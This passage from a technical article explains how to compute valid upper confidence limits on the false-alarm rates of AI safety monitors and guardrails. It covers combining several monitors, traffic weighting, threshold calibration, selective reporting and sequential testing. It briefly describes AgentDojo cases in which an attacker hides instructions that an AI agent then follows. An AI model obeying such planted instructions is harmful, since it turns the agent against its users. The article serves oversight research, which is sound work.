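The third method works because the largest cellwise limit covers all four rates at once with 95% confidence. For a clean audit, it gives the same 1.20% as the plain sum but with a full guarantee, provided the evaluator chose the method in advance.

The direct count can support the claim that at most 1% of benign programming prompts set off any of the four monitors, provided that no more than four prompts are flagged. None of the three methods that start from separate limits can support this claim, even if there are no alarms at all.

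The direct count requires a record of which prompts each monitor flagged, and many published tables give only totals. With only totals, a reader can add the alarm counts, rather than the limits, and compute the exact limit for the sum. The number of different prompts flagged cannot exceed the total number of alarms, so this limit is at least as high as the limit for the true count. In the second audit, the total is four alarms and the limit is 0.91%. If more than one monitor flagged the same prompt, this limit is higher than necessary but still valid. The method works only if all the monitors ran on the same prompts.

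### Monitors tested on separate prompts

Sometimes each monitor has been tested separately. Suppose four vendors each tested one monitor on an independent sample of 1,000 benign programming prompts and saw no alarms. No prompt went through all four monitors, so the evaluator can't count the prompts that would have set off at least one. But the combined rate is at most the sum of the four rates, and the evaluator can still put an upper limit on that sum.

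Robert Buehler published a general method for such problems in 1957. The evaluator first chooses a statistic $T$ that orders all possible results from most to least favourable. Here, $T$ can be the total number of alarms in the four tests. The evaluator then tests each combination of true rates as Clopper and Pearson tested single rates, and rejects it if a result at least as favourable as the observed one has a probability of 5% or less. The upper limit is the highest sum of rates among the combinations that remain:

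$$U = \sup\Big\{\sum_i p_i \;:\; P_{p}(T \le t) > \alpha\Big\}$$

where $t$ is the observed value of $T$ and $p$ stands for the whole list of rates. With a single monitor, this is the Clopper–Pearson limit, and the proof of coverage is the same.

For four clean tests, the probability of no alarms is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{4}(1-p_i)^{1000}$$

For a given sum $s$ of the four rates, this product is largest when the rates are equal, so the evaluator only has to solve $(1-s/4)^{4000} = 0.05$. The solution is

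$$s = 4\,(1-0.05^{1/4000}) \approx 0.299\%$$

This limit equals the one from 1,000 shared prompts and is a quarter of the plain sum. If the monitors' rates sum to 0.3%, the four tests produce three alarms on average, however the rates divide among the monitors. Only about 5% of audits would then produce no alarms.

The separate tests take 4,000 different prompts instead of 1,000, and they cannot measure how often the monitors flag the same prompts. If the four vendors' monitors always flagged the same prompts, the combined rate would be a quarter of the sum of their individual rates, and the shared test would measure that lower rate directly.

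When there are alarms, the sum of the four rates is still four times the average rate over 4,000 trials. The natural limit is therefore four times the exact limit for the total count in 4,000 prompts, or 0.91% for a total of four alarms. Because the four rates can be unequal, the count need not be binomial, and the ordinary proof does not apply. Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, derived Buehler limits for this situation and found that the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limits are "not completely robust" to unequal probabilities, contrary to some earlier claims.

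The exception does not affect audits with few alarms. A 1956 inequality by Wassily Hoeffding implies that, for a given average rate, unequal probabilities make a very low count less likely. At 95% confidence, the ordinary upper limit fails only when every trial but one produces an alarm. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) gives formulas for such limits at every confidence level.

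Engineers have long used Buehler's method for machines that they can test only part by part. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, considers a two-part system that fails if either part fails, just as a set of monitors raises an alarm if any one monitor does. The first part passed all six of its tests and the second all eight. Li's lower limits on reliability at 90% confidence correspond to upper limits on the probability of failure of 31.9% with Buehler's method, 48.9% from combining the two separate limits without adjustment, and 58.3% with Bonferroni. Li notes that the unadjusted figure has no established guarantee at 90%, although its true coverage may be higher than the separate limits can prove. The same is true of sums of cellwise limits.

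Li's example assumes that the parts fail independently. That assumption is doubtful for monitors on the same traffic, so the calculation above uses the sum of the rates instead.

For most statistics, Buehler's method requires a computer search for the combination of rates that gives the highest limit, and if the search stops early, the reported limit is too low. In Li's example, a search that stopped at a reliability of 85% for each part would give a failure limit of 27.75%. If the true reliabilities were 80% and 90%, the system would fail 28% of the time, and the limit would be too low whenever all 14 tests succeeded. That would happen 11.3% of the time, so coverage would be at most 88.7% instead of 90%.

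Li avoids this by dividing the possible rates into boxes and discarding a box only after proving that it cannot change the answer. The reported limit is therefore conservative even if the computer runs out of time. The slowest of four test problems took about 0.28 seconds, but none had more than two parts, and Li names the number of parts as the main unsolved difficulty. Ordering by the total count needs no search when the monitors have equal sample sizes.

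The evaluator has to choose $T$ before seeing the results, because different statistics can give different limits. Buehler's limit is the lowest with guaranteed coverage among limits that never fall as $T$ rises, but this does not make $T$ a good choice. If no test produced an alarm, the choice hardly matters, since that result is the single most favourable one under any sensible statistic.

### Averages over several kinds of traffic

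Developers also combine rates across datasets. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), by the Sing Team at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a small probe that reads a language model's internal state while the model writes. The probe scores both the user's request and the model's answer for signs of harm. The team tested it on five presumably harmless datasets: MATH and GSM8K (mathematics), MBPP (programming), OpenBookQA (school science) and Dolly (general instructions).

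With the larger of two base models, the probe flagged 0.25% of requests in Dolly, 0.13% in OpenBookQA and 0.00% in the other three datasets. The team reports the average of the five rates, which is 0.08% for requests and 0.01% for answers. The team calls these figures apparent rates because nobody has fully checked the datasets for harmful content.

The request score and the answer score act as two monitors on the same items. In Dolly, the probe flagged 0.07% of answers, so a system that reacts to either score would have flagged between 0.25% and 0.32% of items.

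An equal-weight average depends heavily on which datasets the evaluator includes. Most of the guardrails in the comparison flagged almost nothing in the three mathematics and programming sets, so these sets mainly lower the averages. The probe's request rate would be 0.19% if averaged over Dolly and OpenBookQA alone. The average can also hide a poor result on one dataset. Granite Guardian, another guardrail in the comparison, flagged 2.86% of OpenBookQA requests, but its average over the five datasets is 0.65%.

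An average with weights that match a product's traffic is more useful. If a share $w_i$ of benign requests is of kind $i$, the FPR on the whole traffic is $\sum_i w_i p_i$. Suppose that the evaluator has tested $n_i$ independent prompts of each kind and seen no alarms. As in Buehler's method, only combinations of rates that make a clean audit more than 5% likely remain:

$$\prod_i (1-p_i)^{n_i} > 0.05$$

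Since $\ln(1-p_i) \le -p_i$, all these combinations satisfy $\sum_i n_i p_i < \ln 20 \approx 3$. In other words, the audit would have produced fewer than three alarms on average. The weighted rate is highest if all those expected alarms come from the kind of traffic where each tested prompt carries the most weight. Therefore

$$\sum_i w_i p_i \;\le\; 3 \times \max_i \frac{w_i}{n_i}$$

with 95% confidence, apart from the rounding of $\ln 20$ to 3.

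A small dataset with a large weight can determine the whole limit. In their full public versions, the five datasets in the Ant Group test contain about 43,000 items, of which only 974 are MBPP programming problems. If a monitor raised no alarms on any of them, the limit on the equal-weight average would be $3 \times 0.2/974$, or about 0.06%. Doubling the number of programming problems would halve this limit, while having ten times as many mathematics problems would not change it. If the evaluator instead pooled the counts and reported zero alarms in 43,000 items, the limit would be 0.007%, but it would apply to a mixture with only 2% programming.

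In the shared example, suppose users' benign requests are 60% everyday chat, 20% programming, 10% medicine, 5% chemistry and 5% long documents. Monitor B raised no alarms on 1,000 prompts of each kind. The limit on its average rate is $3 \times 0.6/1{,}000$, or 0.18%, so the test results support the claim that B flags at most 0.3% of this traffic. They would also support the claim for any other mix of the five kinds, because an average cannot exceed the highest of the five rates, and the largest cellwise limit is 0.299%.

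A simple extension covers audits with alarms. Let $N$ be the total number of prompts and $K$ the total number of alarms. The weighted rate is then at most

$$N \times \max_i \frac{w_i}{n_i} \times U(K, N)$$

where $U(K,N)$ is the exact limit for $K$ alarms in $N$ prompts. If monitor B raised two alarms in all, the result would be 0.38%. This method treats the alarms as if they came from everyday chat, even if both came from long documents. An evaluator who expects most alarms in rare kinds of traffic can order the results by the weighted observed rate instead, but then has to search for the limit numerically.

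### Pooling and random samples of traffic

Adding up counts from several datasets gives a valid limit for the mixture that the evaluator tested. This is useful if the sample sizes are proportional to the product's traffic. Then $w_i/n_i$ is the same for every kind, and the formula above reduces to $U(K,N)$. With 5,000 prompts split in proportion to traffic, monitor B's limit for a clean audit would fall from 0.18% to 0.06%. But the chemistry sample would shrink to 250 prompts, raising its own limit from 0.299% to 1.19%.

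Pooling is also valid for any mix if the monitor has the same FPR on every kind of traffic. Evaluators rarely have grounds to assume this, and seeing zero false alarms on every kind would not establish it. If the rates differ, the error can be large. For example, a monitor might wrongly flag 0.01% of everyday chat and 3% of chemistry questions. A test with 10,000 chat prompts and 100 chemistry questions would typically produce four false alarms, giving a pooled upper limit of 0.09%. In a product whose traffic is half chemistry questions and half everyday chat, the true rate would be 1.5%.

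A random sample of real traffic needs no weights because each item is drawn from the product's own mix. The number of alarms is therefore binomial, with a rate equal to the weighted average. If all monitors are switched on, the evaluator can count the items that set off any of them and compute one exact limit that covers both the combination of monitors and the mix of traffic.

The first Constitutional Classifiers study, from 2025, used such a sample. It found that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations, which corresponds to 19 conversations, and gave confidence intervals based on the normal approximation. If the classifiers only added refusals, the increase can be treated as a single rate, with an exact limit of 0.56% and a normal-approximation limit of 0.52%. The two methods give similar limits with 19 events, but not in an audit without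 alarms.

The 0.38% is an increase in refused conversations, whereas the 0.05% for the later system is the share of queries refused. A conversation with several queries can be refused at any of them, so the different units may explain part of the difference.

A random sample of traffic also contains some harmful requests, and it has few conversations on rare subjects. If chemistry makes up 1% of conversations, a sample of 5,000 includes about 50 on chemistry, and even with no false positives among them, the upper limit for chemistry would be 5.8%. An evaluator who needs both figures can draw another 1,000 benign chemistry prompts and report them as a separate cell. Adding them to the traffic sample would raise the share of chemistry from 1% to about 17%, and the pooled rate would no longer apply to the product's users.

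## Thresholds and headline cells chosen after looking

The limits in the earlier sections assume that the evaluator fixed the thresholds, the cells to report and the sample size before seeing any results. But developers often set a threshold after looking at the scores of benign items, quote the best cell of a table, or keep testing until a limit is low enough. Some of these choices leave the limits valid if the evaluator follows a fixed rule, but others can make a 95% limit wrong more than half the time.

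### A threshold taken from benign scores

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) audits activation monitors in four settings. In Models Under Pressure, a collection of prompts, the monitor is meant to detect high-stakes situations. In the LASR data, it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. In the AgentDojo test environment, an attacker hides an instruction in data that an AI agent reads, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will follow it. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether an agent will fail at a task in a web browser. An item counts as benign if the event the monitor is meant to predict does not happen.

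Gao sets each threshold with $m$ independent benign items. The monitor scores them, Gao sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and the monitor then raises an alarm only for scores above the $r$-th highest. If no scores are tied, $r-1$ of the calibration items lie above this threshold. The upper limit on the false-positive rate is

$$U = \text{Beta}^{-1}(1-\alpha;\; r,\; m-r+1)$$

which is the exact limit for $r-1$ false alarms in $m$ items. Gao uses the largest $r$ whose limit is no higher than the target.

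The limit is valid even though the same scores also set the threshold, because the rank $r$ depends only on $m$, the target and α. Gao could therefore write $r$ down before scoring anything. The monitor's FPR at this threshold is the share of all benign items that score above the $r$-th highest of $m$ scores. That share follows a beta distribution with parameters $r$ and $m-r+1$, whatever the distribution of scores, and it is at or below $U$ in 95% of calibrations. Tied scores can only make the limit more conservative.

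Gao tried targets of 5% and 10%. The table shows the results for the main activation monitor in each setting.

| Setting | Benign calibration items | Target | Items above the threshold | Exact limit | FPR in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 5% | 0 | 4.25% | 0.99% |
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 10% | 2 | 8.84% | 1.99% |
| LASR | 372 | 5% | 11 | 4.85% | 1.83% |
| LASR | 372 | 10% | 27 | 9.87% | 8.72% |
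| AgentDojo | 100 | 5% | 1 | 4.66% | 0.00% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 10% | 4 | 8.92% | 18.67% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 5% or 10% | no threshold | none | none |

With only 23 benign calibration items, even setting the threshold at the highest score cannot show that the false-positive rate is below 10%. No calibration item scores above that threshold, but the exact upper limit for 0 false positives in 23 items is 12.2%. A 10% target needs at least 29 benign items, and a 5% target needs at least 59. Gao therefore leaves this monitor switched off and does not count its zero alarms as a success.

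Gao states that these guarantees are not simultaneous across suites (groups of related tasks), policies or repeated redeployments. The six limits in the table are not simultaneous either. For all six to hold together with 95% confidence, each would be allowed a 0.83% chance of error. The lowest possible limit for Models Under Pressure would then be 6.7%, so it would no longer have a 5% threshold.

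A monitor may also catch very little at a certified threshold. A common summary of a monitor is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. One version of the AgentDojo monitor, which averages the activations over the whole request, reached an AUROC of 0.92 but at the 5% threshold detected none of 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. This can happen because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while a monitor with a tight false-alarm target uses only the strictest few.

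### A limit of 8.9% and a rate of 18.7%

In AgentDojo, each case combines a user's task with a planted instruction, and the agent attempts the task up to ten times. Gao counts a case as a false alarm if the monitor flags at least one attempt in which the agent did not carry out the planted instruction. At the 10% target, the limit was 8.92%, but 14 of 75 test cases (18.67%) were false alarms.

Bad luck in calibration explains some excess, since the limit is wrong in 5% of calibrations, and Gao's check allows for this. If calibration and test cases are independent draws from one population, the number of test cases scoring above the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores follows a beta-binomial distribution. Here its mean is 3.7 cases, and the chance of 14 or more is 0.17%. The audit contains 18 comparisons (three settings with thresholds, three monitors, two targets), but multiplying that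 chance by 18 still gives only 3.1%. The other two monitors did slightly worse on the same cases at this target, with 15 false alarms each.

Gao concludes that the calibration and test populations differed. The two sets use different user tasks, which may be the reason. Alternatively, cases built on the same user task may tend to give the same result, in which case 75 overstates the number of independent draws. Either way, a Bonferroni adjustment would not have fixed the limit, because it covers chance errors and not a change of population. The test results give a new limit of 27.6% for the test population, if its cases are independent.

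Pooling also hides a difference between suites. At the 5% target, a monitor that reads only the visible text raised false alarms in 2 of 75 cases (2.67%). Both were in the Slack suite, where the rate was 2 of 14 (14.29%). The exact upper limit is 8.2% for the pooled rate and 38.5% for Slack alone. Gao reports the Slack figure as a warning and says the suites are too small for separate certificates.

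### Several chances to raise a false alarm

A monitor usually has more than one chance to raise an alarm during an agent's task. It may score every step, with each step stored as a row in the dataset. The rows' false-alarm rates combine in the same way as those of several monitors on one prompt. If each of a benign task's $n$ rows has a false-alarm probability $p$, the rate for the task is $1-(1-p)^n$ when the rows are independent, and between $p$ and $np$ whether or not they are. At 5% per row, independent rows give a task rate of 22.6% for five rows, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for 20. Gao points out that more row-level test data cannot narrow the range from $p$ to $np$, because those data don't show how alarms cluster within tasks.

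The evaluator can fix this by treating each task, rather than each row, as one item. They take the highest score in each benign task and apply the threshold rule to these maxima. Suppose a monitor raises no alarm on 1,000 rows, one drawn at random from each of 1,000 ten-row tasks. The limit is 0.299% per row, and the lowest limit this result can support for a whole task is ten times that, or 2.99%. If the evaluator runs the monitor on all ten rows of the same 1,000 tasks and gets no alarms, the limit is 0.299% per task. This takes ten times as much scoring but no additional tasks.

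What counts as a task depends on how people use the agent. Gao recalculated the AgentDojo results for a single attempt per case, with a new threshold. At the 10% target, the monitor that combines text and activations had a false-alarm rate of 11.8%, compared with 20% for ten attempts. A company whose agent never retries cannot use the ten-attempt figure. Only four of the ten single-attempt versions had enough benign cases for a 5% threshold.

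### Scanning many thresholds

The threshold rule is safe because it fixes the rank in advance. Developers more often lower the threshold until the observed rate reaches the target. Suppose a developer has 1,000 benign chemistry prompts, wants an FPR of at most 1%, and picks the lowest threshold with ten alarms. The true FPR at that threshold will exceed 1% in 58% of such calibrations.

*Split Fixed Sequence Testing for Precision Control under Multiple Testing*, a worked example from the Python library MAPIE, shows the effect on simulated data. The target is a precision of at least 80%, so at most a fifth of alarms may be false. Among 100 thresholds, the one that just met the target on the calibration data had a precision of 80.7% there and 76.9% on test data. This is a single simulated dataset, but selection biases the calibration precision upward whenever the chosen threshold is the one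 that only just passes.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats the search for a threshold as a set of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis is that its FPR is above the ceiling, and the evaluator computes a binomial p-value like the one used for each cell in Holm's procedure. A threshold is certified if its p-value is small enough to reject the null hypothesis, under any procedure that keeps the probability of certifying even one threshold with an FPR above the ceiling at or below 5%. With 95% confidence, all certified thresholds then have FPRs at or below the ceiling, so the evaluator may use the same data to pick the one that detects the most attacks.

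The binomial p-value suits alarms because an alarm either happens or doesn't. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a more general p-value that also works for partial errors but is less sharp. For four alarms in 1,000 prompts and a 1% ceiling, the binomial p-value is 2.9% and the general one is 7.8%, so only the binomial version certifies the threshold.

With Bonferroni, each of $N$ thresholds must reach a p-value of at most $5\%/N$. For 100 thresholds, 1,000 prompts and a 1% ceiling on the false-positive rate, a threshold can pass with at most one false alarm. Fixed-sequence testing allows four. The evaluator orders the thresholds without using the calibration data, tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. Call a threshold bad if its true false-positive rate exceeds the ceiling. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it certifies the first bad one in the order.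 The order and the true rates determine which one that is before anyone draws a prompt, so the chance of certifying any bad threshold is at most the 5% error rate of that single test.

For false-positive rates, the natural order runs from the strictest threshold to the most lenient, because lowering a threshold can never reduce the number of alarms. Scanning in this order therefore needs no adjustment, however closely spaced the thresholds are. If the evaluator takes the thresholds from the observed scores, the result is essentially Gao's rule.

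Other quantities have no natural order. Precision can rise and fall as the threshold moves, so the MAPIE example uses a separate part of the data to learn an order. The threshold chosen with that order had a precision of 81.5% in the test, close to the target. The threshold chosen with Bonferroni had a precision of 85.6%, so it was stricter than necessary.

A single walk can also end early because of one unlucky candidate near the start. *I-CALM* (2026), a method that lets language models decline to answer, starts several walks at different points and divides the allowance among them. The robot monitor in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) gives each walk an allowance of 0.25%. It requires both a low FPR and early detection of failures, so it uses the larger of the two p-values for each threshold. This applies the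 rule that every test must pass to each threshold in the search, so the allowance has to be divided only among the walks, not between the two requirements.

Evaluators can avoid the search problem by choosing the threshold on one part of the data and computing an ordinary exact limit on the rest. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), which studies software that suppresses false alarms in intensive care, tries this as a stricter variant, but its main method is Learn then Test with a Bonferroni correction. Splitting would have halved its calibration sample of 1,555 events.

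The family must include everything the evaluator might have chosen. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classifiers that can decline to answer, counts every combination of method, threshold and calibration size. If no combination qualifies, the system accepts no images and reports its error rate as undefined, not zero.

Some users want to move the threshold after seeing the results. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives bounds on the share of alarms that are false, and these bounds hold for all thresholds at once. Song and colleagues compare their method with a classical inequality that adds the same margin at every threshold. For an FPR estimated from 1,000 benign prompts, the one-sided version of that inequality adds 3.9 percentage points, which is too much for a monitor with a target below 1%. Their method instead shapes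 the bound to be tight where users are likely to set the threshold.

### The lowest limit in the table

A press release about the shared example would probably quote the cell with the lowest limit, which is 0.299% if at least one of the 20 cells is clean. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that every true rate is just above 0.299% and the cells are independent. At least one cell is then clean in 64% of audits, and in all of those the quoted limit is below the true rate. The quoted limit therefore has 36% coverage, which would fall to 0.6% with 100 independent cells.

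The highest limit in the table does not have this problem because, as an earlier section showed, it is a 95% limit on the largest of the true rates, and therefore on the rate of whichever cell it belongs to. An evaluator may therefore single out the cell with the highest limit after seeing the results, but may not do the same with the cell with the lowest limit.

The evaluator can get a valid limit for the best cell in three ways. The first is to use the Bonferroni limit, 0.597%, which covers all 20 cells at once and so covers any one of them, however it was chosen. The second is to test the chosen cell again on 1,000 fresh prompts, which gives an ordinary limit of 0.299% if there are no alarms. The third is to pick the cell using half of the prompts and compute its limit from the other half. For a cell with no alarms, splitting gives the same limit as Bonferroni, because $0.05^2$ equals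 $0.05/20$. Splitting would give a lower limit than Bonferroni with more than 20 cells and a higher one with fewer.

The guardrail table of Min and colleagues has six cells. A reader who picks JBShield-D on OR-Bench because it had zero false positives should use an upper limit of 0.478% on its false-positive rate instead of 0.299%.

### Reporting three cells out of twenty

Bonferroni protects every cell, including those that nobody reports. Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed a cheaper standard in *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters* (2005). If the evaluator reports $R$ limits and $V$ of them are wrong, the false coverage rate is the expected share of wrong limits:

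$$\text{FCR} = E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

To keep the expected share of wrong limits among those reported at or below $\alpha$, an evaluator who reports $R$ of $m$ cells gives each reported limit an error allowance of $R\alpha/m$. With $\alpha$ = 5% and three cells reported out of 20, the allowance is 0.75%, so each limit has a confidence level of 99.25%. A cell with no alarms in 1,000 prompts then gets a limit of 0.488%, between the cellwise limit of 0.299% and the simultaneous limit of 0.597%. Reporting only one cell gives the Bonferroni allowance, $\alpha/m$. Reporting all 20 requires no adjustment, because the expected share of wrong limits in a full table of 95% limits is already at most 5%.

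*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes the rule as valid for independent estimates and any selection criterion. Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2022), in *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals*, add that the selection rule must be known and meet certain restrictions. Roughly, the exact result of a selected cell must not influence how many cells the evaluator selects. Reporting the three lowest cells meets this condition if a fixed rule breaks ties. If an analyst picks whatever looks interesting in the table, there is no selection rule to check against the condition.

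The four monitors share their prompts, so independence fails too. For one-sided limits, Benjamini and Yekutieli's result also covers a form of positive dependence, in which a high count in one cell makes high counts in the others more likely. This condition may hold if the monitors make the same mistakes, but it may fail if they were trained to complement each other. Without assumptions about dependence or selection, the allowance must be divided by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which is about 3.6 for 20 cells.

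| Method for three clean cells out of 20 | Allowance per limit | Limit for 0 of 1,000 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellwise | 5% | 0.299% | None after selection |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 0.75% | 0.488% | Expected share of wrong limits at most 5%, if the conditions hold |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, any dependence | 0.21% | 0.615% | Expected share of wrong limits at most 5% |
| Bonferroni | 0.25% | 0.597% | All limits correct with 95% confidence |

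The version that holds under any dependence gives a higher limit than Bonferroni here, and its guarantee is weaker. Its limit is lower than Bonferroni's only when the evaluator reports at least four of the 20 cells.

Xu and colleagues remove the extra division for a class of limits built from e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. For the hypothesis that a cell's rate is $p$, one choice is

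$$E(p) = \begin{cases} (1-p)^{-n} & \text{if there are no alarms} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A clean test has probability $(1-p)^n$, so the average of $E(p)$ is exactly 1. Rejecting every rate with $E(p) \ge 1/\alpha$ leaves an upper limit of $1-\alpha^{1/n}$ for a clean cell, the same as the exact limit. Under the theorem of Xu and colleagues, an evaluator can therefore report three clean cells with a limit of 0.488%, whatever the dependence between cells and however the three were selected. However, a cell with even one alarm gets a limit of 100%, and the evaluator has to accept this before seeing the counts. Other e-values give useful limits for cells with alarms, but higher limits for clean cells.

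When the expected share of wrong limits is 5%, the lowest reported limit can be wrong more often than that. Suppose the 20 cells are independent and all have a true rate just above 0.488%. If the evaluator reports the three lowest limits, 5% of the reported limits are wrong on average, but the lowest is wrong in 14% of audits. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) describes the general pattern, in which the top-ranked results get too little coverage and the more moderate ones get too much. Anyone who intends to quote only the lowest of the three limits should use the Bonferroni limit.

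Under this definition, an audit that reports nothing also counts as free of error. Suppose a vendor publishes a limit only if it is below 0.3%, while all the true rates are 0.4%. Every published limit is then wrong. Adjusting the limits makes publication rarer, but any limit that still falls below 0.3% is published and wrong. The false coverage rate stays low because most audits lead to no publication, even though any limit a customer reads is wrong. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) notes that simultaneous coverage implies coverage on average over the selected results, but not the reverse. Simultaneous limits are better for a table that many readers will search for the cells that interest them.

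### Looking again as the data arrive

Each look at a growing dataset is another chance for a limit to be wrong. In the 40-case simulation in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, the share of simulation runs using ordinary 95% intervals that had at least one miss rose from 18.9% with one look to 53.9% with four and 76.2% with 20.

The study's simultaneous band treats each combination of look and case as a cell and applies a Bonferroni correction across all the cells. It missed in at most 0.5% of simulations. With 40 cases, each interval extends 3.23 standard errors to either side for one look and 4.00 for 20 looks, so the extra looks widen the intervals by about a quarter. The band covers only the looks on the original schedule.

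An evaluator who wants to look at the results at any time can use a confidence sequence, which gives a limit for every sample size, with 95% confidence that all the limits are correct. The limits therefore stay valid no matter when or why the evaluator stops.

As long as a monitor has raised no alarm in $n$ independent prompts, the evaluator can report the ordinary limit $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, with $\alpha = 5\%$, and update it after every prompt. A limit is too low only if the clean run reaches a length at which $(1-p)^n$ is below 5%, where $p$ is the true false-positive rate. Since $(1-p)^n$ is the probability of a clean run that long, the probability that any of the limits is too low is also below 5%. After the first alarm, the evaluator keeps the last clean limit and ignores all later results. If the alarm comes at prompt 1,501, the final limit is 0.20%. The two-stage audit of an AI-text detector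 described earlier passed a detector at the 0.1% boundary 7.6% of the time because it kept testing after an alarm and used a fixed-sample limit.

A sequence that makes use of later prompts costs more. For each candidate rate $p$, the evaluator can compute

$$E_n(p) = \frac{1}{(n+1)\,P(X=K;\;n,\;p)}$$

where $K$ is the number of alarms so far. This compares the probability of the data, averaged over all rates from 0 to 100%, with their probability at the rate $p$. If $p$ is the true rate, the ratio behaves like a gambler's capital in a fair game that starts with one unit. By an inequality due to Jean Ville, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the evaluator rejects every rate for which it does. The upper limit is 0.99% for a clean test of 1,000 prompts and 1.82% for one with four alarms, compared with 0.299% and 0.91% when $n$ is fixed. Averaging only over rates up to 1%, if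 the evaluator decides on this beforehand, lowers the limit for the clean test to 0.53%.

Ville's boundary of 20 allows for monitoring that never ends, which is more than most monitors need. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) studies detectors that update their evidence at every token of a text, up to 700 tokens. It takes the highest value that the evidence reaches in each of 4,999 benign reference sequences and sets the threshold at the 250th highest of these maxima. This cuts the evidence required for an alarm to about half of Ville's value. Gao's formula applies to this threshold and gives a 95% upper limit of about 5.5% on the false-alarm rate. The nominal 5% is the average rate over the reference sets that the developer might have drawn.

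An evaluator may both stop early and select cells in the same audit, for example by dropping the worst monitors halfway through and later reporting the best three. Xu and colleagues show that limits from a stopped confidence sequence are built from e-values, so the allowance of $R\alpha/m$ still controls the expected share of wrong limits, even if the evaluator chose both the stopping time and the cells after looking.
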